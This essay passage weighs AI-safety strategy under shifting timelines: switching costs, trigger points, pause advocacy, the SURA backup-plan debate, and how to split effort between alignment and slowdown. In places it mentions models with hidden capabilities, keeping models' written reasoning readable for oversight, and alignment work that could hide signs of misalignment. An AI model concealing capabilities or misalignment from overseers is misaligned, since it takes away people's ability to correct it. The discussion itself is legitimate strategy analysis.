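Switching takes time and money, so the funder needs a stronger reason to leave a strategy than to choose it. With the middle scenario fixed, A's lead over B is 2p − 0.785, where p is the chance of early arrival. If switching loses 0.05 points of good, a funder committed to B should move to A only when p is above about 42%, and one committed to A should move to B only when p is below about 37%. If switching loses 0.2 points, the thresholds are about 49% and 29%. Between the thresholds, both funders should keep their current strategies, even though they agree on every probability.

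Switching can lose more when a project is already partly finished. Suppose two teams are doing four-year projects, each worth 100 units if finished before transformative AI arrives and nothing otherwise. One team has a year left and the other has just begun. A new forecast gives AI a 30% chance of arriving within one year and a 60% chance within four, so the first team's project has an expected value of 70 and the second's has 40. If each team could instead retrain for a quick project with an expected value of 50, the first should finish its current project and the second should switch. The first team's three years of work matter only because they leave less to do.

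A forecaster's dates can move quickly in both directions. Jurkovic, who has led workshops on how to respond to short timelines, originally assumed in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that AGI would arrive in 2027. In February 2026, Jurkovic moved the median to the end of 2029 because predictions for 2025 had been too bullish. In November, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, Jurkovic moved it earlier, to about the end of 2027.

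Someone who began a two-year project because of the February date would have had 15 months of work left when the forecast changed again, and the new median was only 13 months away. Dropping the project would be justified only if there were a better use of those 15 months. If the chance of AGI before the project's end was now 55%, the project still had a 45% chance of finishing in time.

### Can triggers decide in advance?

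People can reduce both panic and procrastination by deciding beforehand what would make them reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late.

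However, they doubt that such triggers should set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, but policy didn't change dramatically after any one of these. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

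METR's report illustrates the difficulty. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. That figure doesn't show that AI had passed the 50% trigger, because the share of an acceleration that AI causes is not the share of research that it automates. A commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* raised a similar problem with Ord's milestones. People will probably disagree for years about whether AI could take over from humanity, as they have about whether AGI already exists.

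Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed a trigger in the opposite direction, saying that people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025. Valentine suspected that AGI would keep seeming imminent without arriving, and meant the post to work roughly like a "stop loss order", an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far.

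A stop-loss order depends on a price that everyone can see. Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today" and asked readers for help. The technology has changed since then, but two people could still disagree about whether the danger feels any different.

A trigger for a review avoids much of this difficulty, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary meeting. But the review has to be quick. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s, and that the most important decisions may have to be made before the evidence is clear. A funder who expects at most six months' warning can't spend three months discussing whether the warning was real. Drafting the alternative grants in advance and naming the person who can approve them would help.

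### Turning towards a pause

The response to METR's report in November 2026 put these ideas to the test. On 13 November, Jurkovic argued that superintelligence could well arrive within two years, perhaps with a median in early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows it. If the leading company then fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within the next six to 12 months. Jurkovic therefore wants most nontechnical safety workers to choose one of three kinds of work:

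- persuading AI companies to pause or slow down without government involvement;
- lobbying California for a law or executive order that would make them do so;
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, but only if there is a major incident in the next six months, roughly ten times as severe as an earlier one involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

The condition on federal lobbying is a trigger with a deadline and a severity threshold, although people will find it hard to agree whether one incident is ten times as severe as another. The first two routes depend on quick decisions by companies or by one state. The second route is also subject to the Swift forecasters' doubts about how long a delay a state could cause.

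For technical people, Jurkovic recommends a wider range of work. Outside organisations should measure AI progress, the automation of research and how companies use their computing power, because a pause would require these measurements. They should also investigate incidents and hidden capabilities from inside the companies, and company staff should give them access and time to do so. Some researchers should keep working on alignment and control in case superintelligence comes soon anyway. This work includes persuading companies to spend more on safety and to keep their models' written reasoning readable, even if this makes the models less capable.

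Jurkovic's advice that "most" nontechnical people should move is reasonable for someone who expects much more leverage in the next year than later, but the date alone doesn't justify it. Suppose 500 people could move, and the next year has a 30% chance of being decisive. With equal leverage and logarithmic returns, 150 of them should work on that scenario. If leverage is three times as high in the next year, the number rises to about 280, or about 310 with square-root returns.

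Crowding could lower that leverage quickly. A California bill needs people who know the legislature, and they can use only so many newcomers. If total impact grows with the square root of the number of lobbyists, the 400th lobbyist adds about half as much as the 100th.

Mowshowitz responded to the wider mood on 18 November with two tests. A plan fails if it assumes more time than a very fast 2027 would allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He adds that when growth is accelerating, a small change in the acceleration can move the date a lot, and that companies or governments may yet slow AI development. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, so a plan probably has to gain time to pass the first test.

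The funder's student training fails the first test, and the emergency plans fail the second. If the funder applied the tests to each grant separately, it would fund neither, although together they cover both possibilities. The tests make more sense for a whole organisation or field. Jurkovic's programme passes the first test easily, but it passes the second only if the people who switch to it can return to slower work later, or if the companies, laws and measurements they influence in 2027 still matter in 2032.

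Lifland's proposal for an American pause and talks with China includes a fallback. If the talks failed, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China down. The proposal's weakness is that it would be hard to agree on when the talks had failed, since people who want to resume and people who want to keep pausing will interpret the same negotiations differently.

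Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, gives a reason to move effort before the evidence is complete. She thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much restraint, and that a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time. If she is right, a mistaken pause is easier to undo than a mistaken decision to build superintelligence. But a country or company that pauses alone may not recover its lead, so its pause isn't fully reversible.

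### Can a hedge make the danger worse?

A backup plan for an AI race differs from home insurance because having the plan might make the race more likely. This possibility was the main issue in a dispute that began just before METR published its report.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants people to work as hard as they can for a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, while keeping a backup plan ready. In the backup plan, safety-minded companies build a joint lead over their rivals, then pause and use it to do alignment research with almost superintelligent AI. They release the result at the last moment before a less careful company overtakes them. This would go better if the companies had better alignment teams and a longer lead.

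Until about 2023, Alexander writes, people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared mainly for the backup. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a pause after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, but that they have now gone too far. He uses "SURA" for the view that safety-minded companies and employees must stop unilaterally and raise awareness, whatever happens to the race afterwards. He objects that this sacrifices the backup for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

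In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that the backup amounts to accelerating the race. Its supporters believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it first. This reasoning sounds more careful than the openly nationalistic case for American dominance, but Buterin sees little practical difference between the two.

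An invented example shows how much depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance, and humanity's chance of a good outcome is 90% with a pause. Without one, it is 40% if the backup is ready and 25% if it isn't. With the backup, the overall chance is

0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 40% = 50%

Giving up the backup would do as well as keeping it only if that raised the chance of a pause from 20% to more than 38%. If the backup improves the odds only from 38% to 40%, raising the chance of a pause to just over 23% would be enough. Alexander believes the backup is valuable and that giving it up would hardly affect the chance of a pause. Buterin's objection is strongest if preparing the backup speeds up the race or makes a pause less likely, because the 20% would then already reflect those effects.

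Neither side can measure these effects, but both can be more specific about which activities cause them. Training another alignment researcher speeds up a race much less than building a more capable model does. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and that quitting a leading company while raising the alarm does work. But he notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, and he thinks the practical differences are smaller than they seem.

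### Alignment or slowing down?

A funder who accepts that both a pause and better alignment would help still has to divide money between them. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged statements privately and revised them until both were ready to publish. They convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer in their positions.

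The simplest argument for slowing AI is that it gives everyone already working on alignment more time. If 1,000 people have two years, they will do 2,000 person-years of work, and ten more researchers would add 20. Ten campaigners would match those ten researchers by delaying AI for 0.02 years, or about a week. That may be difficult, since Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delayed AI by only an estimated two to three days. The comparison also assumes that the extra week is as useful as any other. It might be more useful, because researchers would have better AI systems to study, or less useful, if they had run out of good ideas.

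The following details come only from Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a lighthearted account by an AI system, so they deserve some caution. In it, one side argues that people undervalue activism and should move some money towards it, since Ralph Nader made cars safer without working on car technology. The other thinks the answer depends on the project, and offers a spreadsheet for readers to enter their own estimates.

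The exchange also reportedly covers how alignment work could do harm by hiding the signs of misalignment without fixing it, so that people see fewer warnings and take fewer precautions. But if every worried employee left the AI companies, only optimists would remain. One suggestion is that fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment staff should quit publicly, along with a larger share of the people who make AI more capable. Only a group can follow a mixed strategy like this, since each person has to either stay or leave.

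The second side's top priority is reportedly to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. The answer would be valuable because it could justify shifting money in either direction. If the results don't carry over, more alignment research of the same kind would be worth little, and slowing down would be worth more.

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, an earlier post, argues that the two goals hardly conflict and that the community can pursue both. It acknowledges that this answer probably won't convince everyone. Given diminishing returns, the answer is probably right for the field as a whole, but it doesn't determine where a funder should spend the next million dollars.

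### Should a strategy follow every forecast?

Some campaigners for an AI pause think people focus far too much on new forecasts. In their view, the danger has for years been close enough to act on, and a project that needs rethinking after every new AI model was too fragile from the start. They see people abandon promising work because it wouldn't peak until 2029, then spend months looking for faster but less promising work.

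Suppose a campaign would do 10 units of good in 2027, 20 in 2028 and 30 in 2029, if AI hasn't made it irrelevant by then. The organiser could instead spend four months finding a quicker project that does 15 units a year, and so achieve 10, 15 and 15. If the chances that the work still matters in those years are 70%, 45% and 35%, the campaign is worth

0.70 × 10 + 0.45 × 20 + 0.35 × 30 = 26.5

and the quicker project 19. Even if nothing mattered after 2027, the organiser would have gained nothing by switching.

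This is a good argument against treating the median as a deadline, but forecasts are still useful. A campaigner who demands a pause under any forecast still has to choose between a state law that might pass next year and a treaty that might take eight years. Better forecasts can also persuade officials who don't yet expect powerful AI soon, which could matter more than their effect on people who already do.

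How far a forecast moves matters more than how often it changes. For our funder, a change from 40% to 38% in the chance of early arrival reverses the ranking of A and B, but almost any cost of switching would outweigh the gain. If the November evidence instead raised the chance from 30% to 60%, A would go from trailing B by 0.185 points to leading by 0.415. A funder still paying for B should then move the money to A without waiting for the next forecast.
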